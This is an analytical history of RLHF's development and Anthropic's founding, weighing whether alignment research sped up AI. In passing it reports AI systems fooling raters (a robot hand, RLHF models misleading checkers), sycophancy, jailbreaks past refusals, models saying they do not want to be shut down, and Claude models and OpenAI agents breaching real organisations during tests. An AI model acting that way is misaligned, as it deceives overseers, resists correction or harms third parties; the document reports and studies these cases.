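Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train it to take the actions they rated highly. He did not expect the basic version to be enough, because people cannot always tell what an action will lead to, and a dangerous system might behave well until it was too powerful to correct.

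The first experiments already showed that human raters can be fooled. Researchers tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using feedback from people who watched video clips of it. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

Christiano hoped to deal with such failures through more elaborate methods. In iterated amplification, a person works with several AI assistants to judge something that none of them could judge alone. In debate, which his colleague Geoffrey Irving proposed, two AIs argue and a person decides who is right. Both methods train AI on human judgments, which are slow and expensive to collect. Most machine-learning researchers Christiano spoke to before 2017 thought such training was impractical, so they had little interest in what would go wrong later.

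The 2017 paper *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, which Christiano wrote with colleagues from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Shane Legg, showed that learning from human feedback was practical. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. Christiano had considered using artificial feedback, but Dario Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that using real people would be more convincing.

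He wanted to move on to language models at once and build a prototype of amplification by the end of 2018. Both steps took about two and a half times as long as he expected. Irving, who had joined OpenAI in mid-2017, led the larger team that finished the first language-model version in 2019, while others at the company were building GPT-2.

### From the research to the chatbots

Irving then left for DeepMind and Christiano took over his team, which improved the method until it seemed ready for products. Ryan Lowe, who had written about the hype around GPT-2 as a doctoral student, led the work of applying the method, which produced InstructGPT in early 2022. Christiano had left OpenAI at the start of 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, to work on theory.

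ChatGPT also descended from WebGPT, a model that could search the internet. John Schulman, a reinforcement-learning researcher who had been at OpenAI from the beginning, was working on it in 2021. Richard Ngo recalls in *What just happened?* that Schulman presented WebGPT as alignment work, roughly because a model that could look things up would be more honest. This attracted several researchers who cared about alignment. Someone who was around the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because it kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF but dropped the unreliable browsing. A commenter who had been on OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team replied that they had argued at the time that honesty was a poor justification for WebGPT.

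At DeepMind, Irving had to overcome Demis Hassabis's belief that a system trained only on text would lack any grounding in the real world. He answered that people are grounded in the world and have put what they know into language. With Jack Rae he started the language model Gopher. Others took over scaling it up, and Irving led development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF and presented as alignment research. Hassabis had doubted the method would work because it seemed too easy. He later said that the raw networks were not very compelling to talk to, and that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot".

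### The small model that beat the large one

InstructGPT provided the best-known evidence that RLHF mattered commercially. OpenAI's raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. If preference is a fair measure of usefulness, training on human feedback improved the model more than making it over 100 times larger did.

Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, objected that the comparison was probably biased, because OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on the preferences of the people who then judged it. Ngo at first thought this made little difference to his argument, since a hundredfold gap left plenty of room for error, but he later conceded that it could bring the number "a long way down". OpenAI had partly tested the objection by asking raters who had supplied no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT about as often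 as the original raters did. But OpenAI had hired them for the same kind of job, so their preferences may still have differed from those of ordinary users.

The result is also weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than Ngo suggests. He describes the large model as having had supervised fine-tuning, but in the InstructGPT paper it was the original GPT-3, and the supervised version was a separate baseline. The small model therefore had the advantage of both training on example answers and reinforcement learning. When OpenAI compared models of the same size, the reinforcement-trained one beat the supervised one, but by much less than it beat GPT-3.

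### Whether supervised training would have been enough

The main dispute about RLHF took place on LessWrong in early 2023, between Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the site. Christiano had written that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line", because imitating good examples worked nearly as well. This baffled Habryka, coming two months after ChatGPT's launch, because he thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

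Christiano replied that OpenAI had also improved the underlying model a great deal since GPT-3. It had designed ChatGPT for conversation with ordinary people rather than as a tool for programmers, and anyone could try it. Most of the public had not noticed how good language models had become, so they saw years of progress all at once. He thought a version trained only on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. As evidence, he cited two OpenAI models from 2022, text-davinci-002, which was trained with supervised methods, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. The comparisons he had seen showed a real but modest difference between them.

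Habryka thought that good example dialogues would have been much harder to produce, and that supervised training gave developers less control over what a chatbot must never say. He believed earlier chatbots had failed mainly because of this weaker control, while Christiano blamed their weaker underlying models. Another participant suggested that both could be right, since RLHF might do little to improve a chatbot's good answers but a lot to prevent bad ones. A large company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care mostly about preventing bad answers.

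An apparent test of Habryka's argument came in February 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened users and told a journalist that it loved him. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka argued that, if so, the next best method had produced something "economically unviable", and RLHF was what had made chatbots viable products.

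Sydney was a poor test. Ngo repeats as fact that Microsoft did not use RLHF, but Gwern had only inferred this in the 2023 discussion. Gwern also pointed out that Sydney could search the web, which let users plant pages for it to find. Another participant thought Microsoft had done the supervised training badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, though neither used RLHF. Habryka offered to bet that more supervised training alone would leave Sydney with far worse failures than ChatGPT, but nobody seems to have accepted.

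Later research supports Christiano on the quality of ordinary answers. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues at Meta fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no reinforcement learning. People found its answers at least as good as those of text-davinci-003 in 65 percent of cases. But the researchers wrote that the model was less robust than commercial products, and that a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer. Habryka expected supervised training to fall short on this kind of robustness.

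The reinforcement learning step turned out to be replaceable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes a way to train a language model directly on raters' comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The method did about as well in tests of summaries and short dialogues. So developers could have done without the algorithm that OpenAI used in 2022, but the method still needs people to compare answers, the part of RLHF that Christiano and Irving had worked to make practical.

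### Who else would have built it

Christiano thought that somebody was certain to develop RLHF sooner or later, even without him, and that doing it early had been valuable. He also believed that Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have turned to language models after GPT-3 and made something equally good anyway.

Habryka did not accept Schulman as an example, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had convinced him that it removed an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this, since Schulman liked making useful things. Habryka wanted to see a team with no connection to Christiano or his ideas at another company, but as far as he knew there was none. Anthropic had RLHF, but its founders had come from OpenAI.

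Irving had also led the work on Sparrow, which DeepMind presented two months before ChatGPT, so it is not an example of an RLHF chatbot built by people outside alignment. Ngo's history strongly supports Habryka here. All three laboratories that had RLHF chatbots in 2022 got them from people who said they were working on alignment, and each group could point to the others as proof that someone else would build one anyway.

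Google's LaMDA is better evidence for Christiano. Google had a capable chatbot by early 2022 without RLHF or help from his colleagues. But it had not released LaMDA to the general public, and ChatGPT's success made holding back a much greater business risk. Someone would probably have released a popular chatbot within a year or two, but it might have been less reliable, and it might have come from a company with more to lose from a scandal.

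Habryka said he had argued for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to commercial use. He recalled Christiano answering that if this were true, people focused on capabilities would already be working on it. Habryka warned that he might be misremembering the details. If his memory is right, he made the correct prediction well before ChatGPT, and Christiano wrongly assumed that commercial researchers would already have noticed the opportunity.

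### The $10 billion claim

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano found this unreasonable. He listed other events that had shaped investment in AI, including the founding of OpenAI, the invention of the transformer, Google's decision not to scale language models aggressively, Microsoft's willingness to fund OpenAI, and the release of GPT-3. He argued that if each got credit on the scale Habryka gave ChatGPT, their combined effects would far exceed the total variation to be explained.

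Habryka answered with a rough guess that total investment in AI in 2023, including spending inside companies such as Google, would be $200 billion to $500 billion. He guessed that this total might vary by half from one year to another, and that perhaps half of the variation depended on which products succeeded. Product success would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT would need to be responsible for 8 to 20 percent of that. This seemed plausible to him because ChatGPT was the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

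Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining investment so broadly. Under that definition, an extra $10 billion would be a rise of 2 to 5 percent, and he was "probably happy to agree" with that. He also pointed out a flaw in his own objection. When causes are independent, their variances add up, and each variance is the square of the cause's typical effect. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, its variance is 100² = 10,000, which is also the total for a hundred independent causes that each typically move it by $10 billion (100 × 10²). Many events can therefore each have a surprisingly large effect without exceeding the total, as long as some push investment up and others push it down.

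The calculation still depended on Habryka's guess about the total, which another participant thought was much too high. If a large technology company spent $50 billion a year on AI, with $2 of equipment for every $1 of salary, it would employ about 55,000 people to work on AI. The participant instead estimated about $50 billion for all the major companies together.

### Days, weeks and the break-even point

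Christiano and Habryka disagreed less than it had seemed once they agreed on what the $10 billion meant. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by 1 to 4 weeks, and Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka thought the new money would go more directly into AGI than most AI spending, and would speed it up three to five times as much per dollar. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made competition much fiercer.

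The difference is large enough to change the sign of the result in the break-even model, with the same invented values as before (a benefit of 0.05 percentage points and a harm of 0.02 for each week lost).

| Estimate for ChatGPT | Weeks brought forward | Net risk reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, low | 1 | +0.03 |
| Christiano, high | 4 | −0.03 |
| Habryka, low | 8 | −0.11 |
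| Habryka, high | 16 | −0.27 |

RLHF is responsible for only part of these effects of ChatGPT. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Half of his range is 4 to 8 weeks, and the research would still have raised risk, by 0.03 to 0.11 points. If RLHF accounted for less than about 16 percent of the impact, it would have reduced risk on balance even at the top of Habryka's range. Christiano's view that supervised training would have done about as well implies a small share, so the verdict on RLHF depends more on the argument about example dialogues than on the argument about billions of dollars.

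Christiano later guessed that his part in RLHF and early language-model training from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days. He thought this would put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI in that period, but outside the top ten. In the model, four days would add about 0.01 points of risk, well below the assumed benefit. Christiano called his estimates wild guesses, and he had an obvious interest in a low figure.

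Habryka worried more about who was racing. He expected Google and Microsoft to be less careful than the leaders of the smaller laboratories, and he expected regulation to be much harder once both companies were committed to AI. Someone replied that big companies often welcome rules that burden their smaller competitors. The break-even model leaves out both possibilities.

### The overhang argument

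Christiano had another reason to think the lost weeks did little damage. He argued that without RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer and progress would have been slower for a while, but investment would have grown much faster once they realized their mistake. He preferred a world in which training the first transformative AI costs $10 billion to one in which it costs $1 billion, because at $1 billion developers could still quickly increase their spending tenfold. He also expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers could study systems that were nearly dangerous. On this view, it was worth losing a week in 2022 to make the final stage slower. He thought effects like these would cancel most of the benefit of holding RLHF back.

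In August 2026, Ngo gave several reasons for distrusting this argument. He said the obvious model of progress is that work takes time, so starting earlier lets people get further. He added that progress compounds, as Christiano himself had argued about AI that helps to improve AI. Safety researchers had also used overhangs to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness in turn, each time assuming that something else would limit progress later. Ngo called this the "bottleneck of the gaps", because the assumed bottleneck was always something that safety researchers had not yet found a reason to accelerate.

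The supply of computer chips was the best candidate for a lasting limit. Ngo recalls Sam Altman arguing in person, in 2022 or 2023, that faster progress on algorithms would reduce the overhang of unused computing power. Ngo was shocked when he later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the overhang. By then AI was also attracting so much capital that chip supply looked like a weaker limit. Many safety researchers, including Christiano, now take seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AI rapidly improves itself on existing chips. Ngo thinks that people who believe this can no longer defend past acceleration as a way to avoid a hardware overhang.

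One reply to Ngo was that he had misunderstood the argument. Its defenders had always accepted that acceleration would bring the dangerous period closer. They claimed that the period would last longer because the world would have fewer chips when it began, and this also applies to a software-only singularity. The reply is correct but incomplete, because it assumes that early excitement does not bring in money for more chips. If ChatGPT caused companies to build data centres years sooner, the dangerous period could start earlier and there could still be plenty of hardware available. The commenter who defended the overhang argument admitted that this could undermine it and had not worked through the details. Another commenter thought the money had come at almost the worst time, because the steepest growth in hardware now seemed likely to coincide with AI starting to improve itself.

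The strength of the argument also depends on how long the delay would have been without ChatGPT. A few more weeks of ignorance about language models would not have created much of an overhang, so someone who accepts Christiano's low estimate of ChatGPT's effect on timelines should not expect its release to have had a large benefit either.

### Whether it made models safer

RLHF made language models better behaved in ordinary use. When given a text to work from, InstructGPT invented facts in 21 percent of its answers, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. When researchers asked both models for respectful answers, InstructGPT gave about a quarter fewer toxic ones. But ChatGPT users soon found that they could get past its refusals by putting a forbidden request in a strange style or a made-up story.

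The results are worse for the problem that most concerned Christiano. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers to questions about long passages. RLHF did not make the model more accurate, but it increased the rate at which people accepted its wrong answers by 24 percentage points. On programming tasks, the increase was 18 points. Like the robot hand in 2017, the models had learned to look right. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users excessively, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' ratings.

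Critics had worried that RLHF would cover up such problems. Christiano answered that researchers could still train models without it, and that it gave them realistic examples of systems that mislead their supervisors. Wen and colleagues' experiment produced one such example. RLHF does not cause every problem that researchers find in models trained with it. In 2022 Anthropic reported that its larger chatbots were more likely to say they did not want to be shut down. One participant in the LessWrong discussion noted that Anthropic had found much the same in large models not trained with RLHF.

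Christiano's case depended on RLHF leading to better methods, and this part of the plan has gone badly. In 2023 he said the most compelling objection to him was that most of the follow-up work had not succeeded with GPT-3, so safety researchers could have worked on something else and waited for others to develop RLHF. He had expected debate and similar methods to show interesting results with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but they needed a model about 100 times larger. Ngo writes that, to a first approximation, the next step "never came". Anthropic instead handed more and more of the judging to AI systems. The benefit of 0.05 points assumed in the break-even model may therefore be too high.

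### Ngo's wider charge and the replies

*What just happened?* treats RLHF as one case of a pattern. Irving told Sebastian Mallaby that when OpenAI's early models would not follow instructions, the team decided to "just make the language models stronger". Amodei justified building larger models partly by saying that safety research needed them. According to Ngo, Christiano opposed this internally. At DeepMind, some argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than reinforcement learning. Ngo finds this motive hard to believe because the same laboratories then added reinforcement learning to their language models. Anthropic's first paper described a plan to make a language assistant helpful, honest and harmless, but its researchers had to build the assistant first.

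Ngo is not sure that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He complains that alignment researchers, himself included, chose convenient assumptions about what would have happened without them, and that almost nobody challenged these assumptions because the community disliked criticising powerful people. He also blames Christiano for not publicly criticising OpenAI while working there. He notes that the first version of Christiano's defence of RLHF, which appeared soon after ChatGPT's launch, did not mention ChatGPT.

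The most detailed reply came from Sam Marks, who leads the team at Anthropic that works on supervising AI systems stronger than their supervisors. Marks thought Christiano had been right to begin with RLHF, since nobody can tell whether debate adds anything without first testing the simpler method. He expected almost any progress on alignment to make AI easier to sell, because many of the faults that annoy customers are alignment problems. So even though alignment work had accelerated AI, it might still have done more good than harm. He also thought the present could easily have been worse, with AI systems more willing to cause havoc or reasoning in a form that people could not read. But he agreed with Ngo that the overhang arguments looked "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

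Ngo answered that much of this was luck, and Marks agreed that luck had played a large part. Marks has a professional interest in the value of alignment work at AI companies. The advantages he listed are real, but it is much harder to show that RLHF caused them, because large language models already wrote readable English before anyone trained them on human preferences.

Another critic said Ngo could not call the bets bad without comparing the amount of harm and benefit. Ngo admitted he couldn't show that the harm outweighed the benefit, and said he was relying on signs that people had fooled themselves. A different commenter estimated that the whole safety community had sped up AI by at most 24 to 48 months, a range that overlaps with Ryan Greenblatt's guess for effective altruists at OpenAI.

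Eliezer Yudkowsky's reaction at the time is the most interesting evidence about foresight, because he had no interest in defending OpenAI. He praised the company's human-feedback research, and when someone reminded Ngo of this, Ngo said it moved him a little from thinking that RLHF had gone wrong predictably towards thinking that it had been a reasonable bet. Yudkowsky was praising the 2020 summarisation paper, because its researchers had expected the method to fail under too much optimisation and had measured when it did. He could have approved of this careful research and still thought RLHF commercially dangerous. But his praise does suggest that even the field's best-known pessimist did not see the work mainly as a help to the AI industry.

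By September 2026 Christiano had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In a comment on his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, a critic wrote that affiliation with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the critic, "to behave in low-integrity ways". The critic called him the closest thing to a leader of the pragmatic part of AI safety and suggested that others disaffiliate from the research community he had influenced. Another commenter wondered whether he still had that much influence, since he had largely stopped posting when he went to work for the US government.

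## The founding and growth of Anthropic

In 2021, Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues from OpenAI founded Anthropic. Five years later, its models are among the strongest in the world. Critics blame the founders both for scaling up models at OpenAI and for creating a competitor when they left.

### The case for building GPT-3

Amodei wanted bigger language models partly for safety research. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI needed a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". He also believed that AGI mostly required computing power, and had argued this around 2018 in a long document he never released. Ngo writes in *What just happened?* that Amodei foresaw faster progress than almost anyone else, but also expected AGI to have arrived by now.

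OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2 implied that a larger model would be more dangerous. According to Hao's *Empire of AI*, Amodei concluded that OpenAI should build one as fast as possible but delay its release. He thought a long lead would give his team time to make the model safe before somebody more careless caught up. Ngo understands that Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China.

Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them for one model. Most researchers then considered a few dozen chips a lot for a training run. Many of his colleagues doubted the plan would work, and some preferred to scale up in smaller steps, which they considered more scientific and predictable. Sutskever, Brockman and Altman backed him, and the result was GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2.

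Earlier scaling had helped to pay for that computer. Hao writes that Bill Gates was the last holdout at Microsoft against its first investment in OpenAI. He wanted a model that could digest books and answer questions about them. In April 2019 OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle to show him an enlarged GPT-2. It persuaded him just enough for the deal to go through.

Amodei's plan needed secrecy, because a lead is useful only until rivals know what to copy. But OpenAI published a paper about GPT-3 in May 2020 and began offering the model to outside developers in June. Gwern recalls in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that most people had expected the gains from size to run out, but they had not. According to Gwern, people still scoffed at first about a "colossal waste", and researchers changed their minds over the next six months as they saw what the model could write.

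Google and Meta were slower to respond to GPT-3 than their researchers were. Hao reports that DeepMind gave language models more resources after GPT-3, but that Google's leaders ignored a proposal from Jeff Dean, the head of Google Research, to pool the company's computing power for one giant model. Meta's leaders were not interested either. Both companies changed course only after ChatGPT came out. GPT-3 therefore seems to have contributed to the race mainly by making ChatGPT possible.

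### What a scaling law predicts

In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI had published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Four of its authors, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic. They trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). When a model has enough text to learn from, its loss falls along a smooth curve:

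loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters. Making a model ten times larger multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a reduction of 16 percent. The formula gives a loss of 2.3 for a model of GPT-2's size and 1.6 for one of GPT-3's size. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, falls from about 10 to 5, so the larger model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5 equally likely tokens instead of 10. The paper gives similar curves for the amount of text and computing.

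A company can train a series of small models, fit a curve to their results, and estimate how well a model 100 times larger will predict text before paying to train it. The estimate doesn't show which new skills will appear or whether customers will want them, but it greatly reduces the chance of paying for a huge model that turns out no better than a small one. The blogger henryaj argues in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that there would have been "no appetite" for training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars without this knowledge.

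Anthropic's account supports part of that. In a passage reproduced in *Just Pivot to AI*, the company writes that its future founders led the work on GPT-3 "justified in part by these results". henryaj admits that all this might have happened anyway, and there is some evidence that it would have. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese search company, had already published similar curves in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They did not follow up with anything like GPT-3, however, so the field may still have needed someone willing to commit a supercomputer to training a model on the strength of those curves.

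### Who wanted to hold the paper back

henryaj compares the scaling laws with the nuclear chain reaction. The physicist Leo Szilard realised that it could lead to a bomb, kept his findings from other scientists, and pressed the United States to build one only when Germany seemed to be doing so. Ngo made a harsher comparison when he first published *What just happened?*. He contrasted Amodei with poorer outsiders who had kept quiet about discoveries that could speed up AI, and wrote that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back even the scaling-laws paper.

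Ngo later retracted this. One commenter told him that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months. Another had heard years earlier, from a source he described as well placed, that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo replied that he had no inside information and had inferred Amodei's view from Amodei's position as team leader and senior author. He still found it odd that a paper would be published against its team leader's wishes, and suspected the source was being too charitable.

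Neither report establishes what Amodei wanted. The second is anonymous hearsay, and the six-month delay could have happened because he resisted publication, because he only wanted a head start, or because an ordinary review was slow. But the reports do remove the evidence for Ngo's original charge. Suppressing only the scaling laws would not have protected OpenAI's lead for long, because the GPT-3 paper, which OpenAI published four months later, would still have revealed most of what mattered to competitors.

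### The founding theory and the first money

Anthropic's founders believed that some of the most important safety problems appear only in the largest models, so anyone who wants to study those problems needs such models. A safety-minded company at the frontier could also set standards that rivals would feel pressure to match, which Amodei called a "race to the top". Governments would listen to such a company because it knew the technology first-hand. This requires Anthropic to stay near the frontier, which takes a lot of money and therefore products that people want to buy.

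The first investors came largely from the safety community. Jaan Tallinn, who had backed DeepMind ten years before, led a $124 million round in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. In April 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million, about $500 million of it from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent effective altruist. FTX supplied roughly 70 percent of the money from the first two rounds. The exchange collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. In 2024 its bankruptcy administrators sold its Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion.

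Ordinary investors might have replaced this money eventually. Google and Amazon committed billions to Anthropic in 2023, but by then they had seen from ChatGPT how much money a chatbot could make. In 2021 Anthropic had no product, and it would probably have started smaller or later without backers who cared about safety.

If Anthropic's founders had not started the company, they might well have gone on building larger models at OpenAI, which lost several of its most effective people when they left. Anthropic could therefore have had almost no effect on the speed of AI progress in its first year or two. Its later growth is harder to excuse this way, because Anthropic brought in money and staff that OpenAI would not have had.

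### Holding back, and then taking the lead

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. According to henryaj, Anthropic did offer a private preview before ChatGPT came out. It opened Claude more widely in March 2023, after the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

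Ngo gives Anthropic credit for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT. A commenter on *What just happened?* called this one of the most consequential decisions in the history of AI safety, if it happened as described, but noted that the public account came from Amodei and wanted to hear it from someone with less at stake. The commenter was also unsure that the decision was good. If Claude had come first, Anthropic might now have the household name and political influence that OpenAI gained. Holding Claude back gave the world a few extra months at most, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

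The evidence for a broader promise is weaker. Ngo writes of Amodei's "intention for Anthropic not to advance capabilities" and complains that Amodei never discussed it publicly, but cites no document or quotation. After Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, LessWrong users reported that Amodei had told Moskovitz the company would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. That report is second-hand, and "meaningfully" is open to interpretation. Anthropic announced that the largest Claude 3 model beat its competitors on most common tests, which is hard to reconcile with even a loose version of the promise.

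Anthropic was telling investors something different well before Claude 3. In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document in *Anthropic's $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI*. Anthropic planned to build a model ten times more capable than the strongest of the day, and told investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. The document is the best-sourced statement of Anthropic's private intentions, and anyone who read it had little reason to expect the company to stay behind its rivals.

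By late September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests, with 58 points. Earlier that month, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and another Anthropic model had tied at 53. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to one unnamed source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Amodei said that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter, and that the company had planned for tenfold.

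On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them internal, had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured security tests, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that one of the models, Mythos 5, had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. After the July disclosure, Anthropic halted outside security tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

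### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), developed with the organisation now called METR. The policy sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Before training or releasing a model at a higher level, Anthropic would have to put stronger protections in place. If its models improved faster than its protections, it would pause.

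The promise answered an obvious objection to a safety company that races, because it set a point at which the company would stop. It also led Anthropic to add protections against theft and against misuse for biological and other weapons when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the next level. Anthropic did not have to pause, however, so nobody learned whether it would keep that part of the promise.

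Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, no longer contains an unconditional promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic has replaced the old rules with published safety roadmaps and reports on the risks of its models.

There is a reasonable argument for this change, since a company that pauses while equally careless rivals continue loses influence and gains the world only a little time. But that was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and won goodwill for it. *Have we already lost?* (2026), whose author helped to set out METR's original case for such policies, concludes that voluntary promises by single companies are unlikely to hold.

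### The concentration of safety researchers

A commenter under *What just happened?* guessed that 90 percent of Anthropic's staff now work on capabilities. The commenter suggested that if people worried about AI had refused to build it, most of the staff could have worked on safety instead, and there might have been many more independent groups like METR. This assumes that the same people would have found funding and interesting problems elsewhere, which an AI company can provide much more easily than a charity can.

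*Have we already lost?* estimates that Anthropic employed the largest share of the field's skill-weighted talent in 2024 and more than half by 2026. It doesn't treat this as harmful in itself, since a safer company may need those people to win. But if Anthropic is wrong about an important question, or money and status distort its judgement, much of the field is likely to share the mistake. One reader objected that plenty of other safety organisations exist. Another thought the claim was false for policy and public opinion but plausible for technical work, because many worrying behaviours don't appear in the small models that outsiders can afford to study.

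The independence of researchers inside the company matters too. Sam Marks of Anthropic wrote in the discussion of Ngo's post that its leaders had been generally reasonable when safety staff asked for things, then added that if they had tricked him, they would probably trick others. He did not think joining an AI company for political leverage was currently a strong plan. He recommended that people who want to improve the world work at METR, Redwood Research or one of several other groups rather than take a job speeding up a favourite developer.

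Marks also publishes less of his work than he used to, because some of it reveals how Anthropic trains its models and some would make rivals' models more valuable. This weakens the claim that frontier research at Anthropic makes everyone safer, since an unpublished discovery protects only Anthropic's models.

### Whether rivals followed

Anthropic's defenders claim that most of its benefits come from its influence on others. Their best example is its scaling policy. OpenAI published a similar framework three months later, and DeepMind followed in May 2024, the same month that 16 companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to write such policies. But these documents are weaker than they sound. *Have we already lost?* judges that OpenAI's and DeepMind's were probably the next best after Anthropic's but much less strict, that many others never mention withdrawing a model, and that xAI may already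 have violated its own. When Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge, it moved closer to the competitors whose standards it had hoped to raise.

OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face break-in was longer and more visible than any these policies had forced on a company before, although some work resumed under stronger controls. The break-in, an attack on a real company, explains the pause better than Anthropic's example does.

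Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, is a clearer case of scientific leadership. Chris Olah led this work at OpenAI, then co-founded Anthropic and continued it there. Even Ngo praises his team's early research. In 2024, OpenAI and DeepMind both published work using a method that Anthropic had helped popularise. The practical gains have been modest so far. DeepMind's team reported disappointing results in 2025 and moved some of its effort elsewhere. *Have we already lost?* lists the more ambitious interpretability projects among several research programmes that have not produced large benefits. Marks notes that many people in the field consider it unhealthy and full of illusory progress.

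Anthropic has also been more supportive of regulation than its competitors. In 2024 it asked for changes to SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI, and then wrote that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed the drawbacks. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder successor, SB 53, which became law. OpenAI didn't call for mandatory national rules until September 2026, after its agents had attacked another company.

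This support has a political downside. The Trump administration opposes much of the AI safety agenda, and *Have we already lost?* reports that some officials see the whole field as a plot by Anthropic to capture regulators. The administration also designated the company a supply-chain risk during a dispute. Ngo counts Anthropic's resistance as one of the few examples of people in AI safety standing up to power. That resistance could be admirable and still harm the cause if officials now see any warning about AI as marketing for Claude.

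On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei’s suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed a model over its own safety concerns.

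The promise on evaluators is the most direct evidence that a rival will follow Anthropic. Its value depends on what the evaluators may see and publish, and whether anyone must act on their findings. Anthropic made no comparable promise to slow down alone, and it launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later. Fortune (2026) reports that another insider, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, raised the alarm in the same month as Amodei. He warned that one of the main ways to check whether models follow their users' intentions was becoming less effective. Companies that fear the same danger may take similar steps without one of them leading.

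Some people think Anthropic should have tried much harder to negotiate with its competitors. In one online exchange, a participant estimated that a serious attempt to coordinate with OpenAI and Google had about a 10 percent chance of success, and suggested hiring a full-time team of professional negotiators. The other participant put the chance at 1 to 2 percent, citing commercial pressure, antitrust law and the difficulty of including companies such as Meta and xAI.

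### A bet on what the company does later

Few defenders argue that Anthropic's safety work has already made up for its contribution to the race. One participant in the discussion of *What just happened?* described the founding as a bet that the company's later good actions would outweigh the damage it had done to alignment so far. A critic of Anthropic argued in 2025 that scaling GPT and then founding a competitor had each shortened the time to AGI so much that nothing else the founders did could compensate. That claim is too strong without an estimate of how much time was lost and what a careful company might achieve at the decisive moment.

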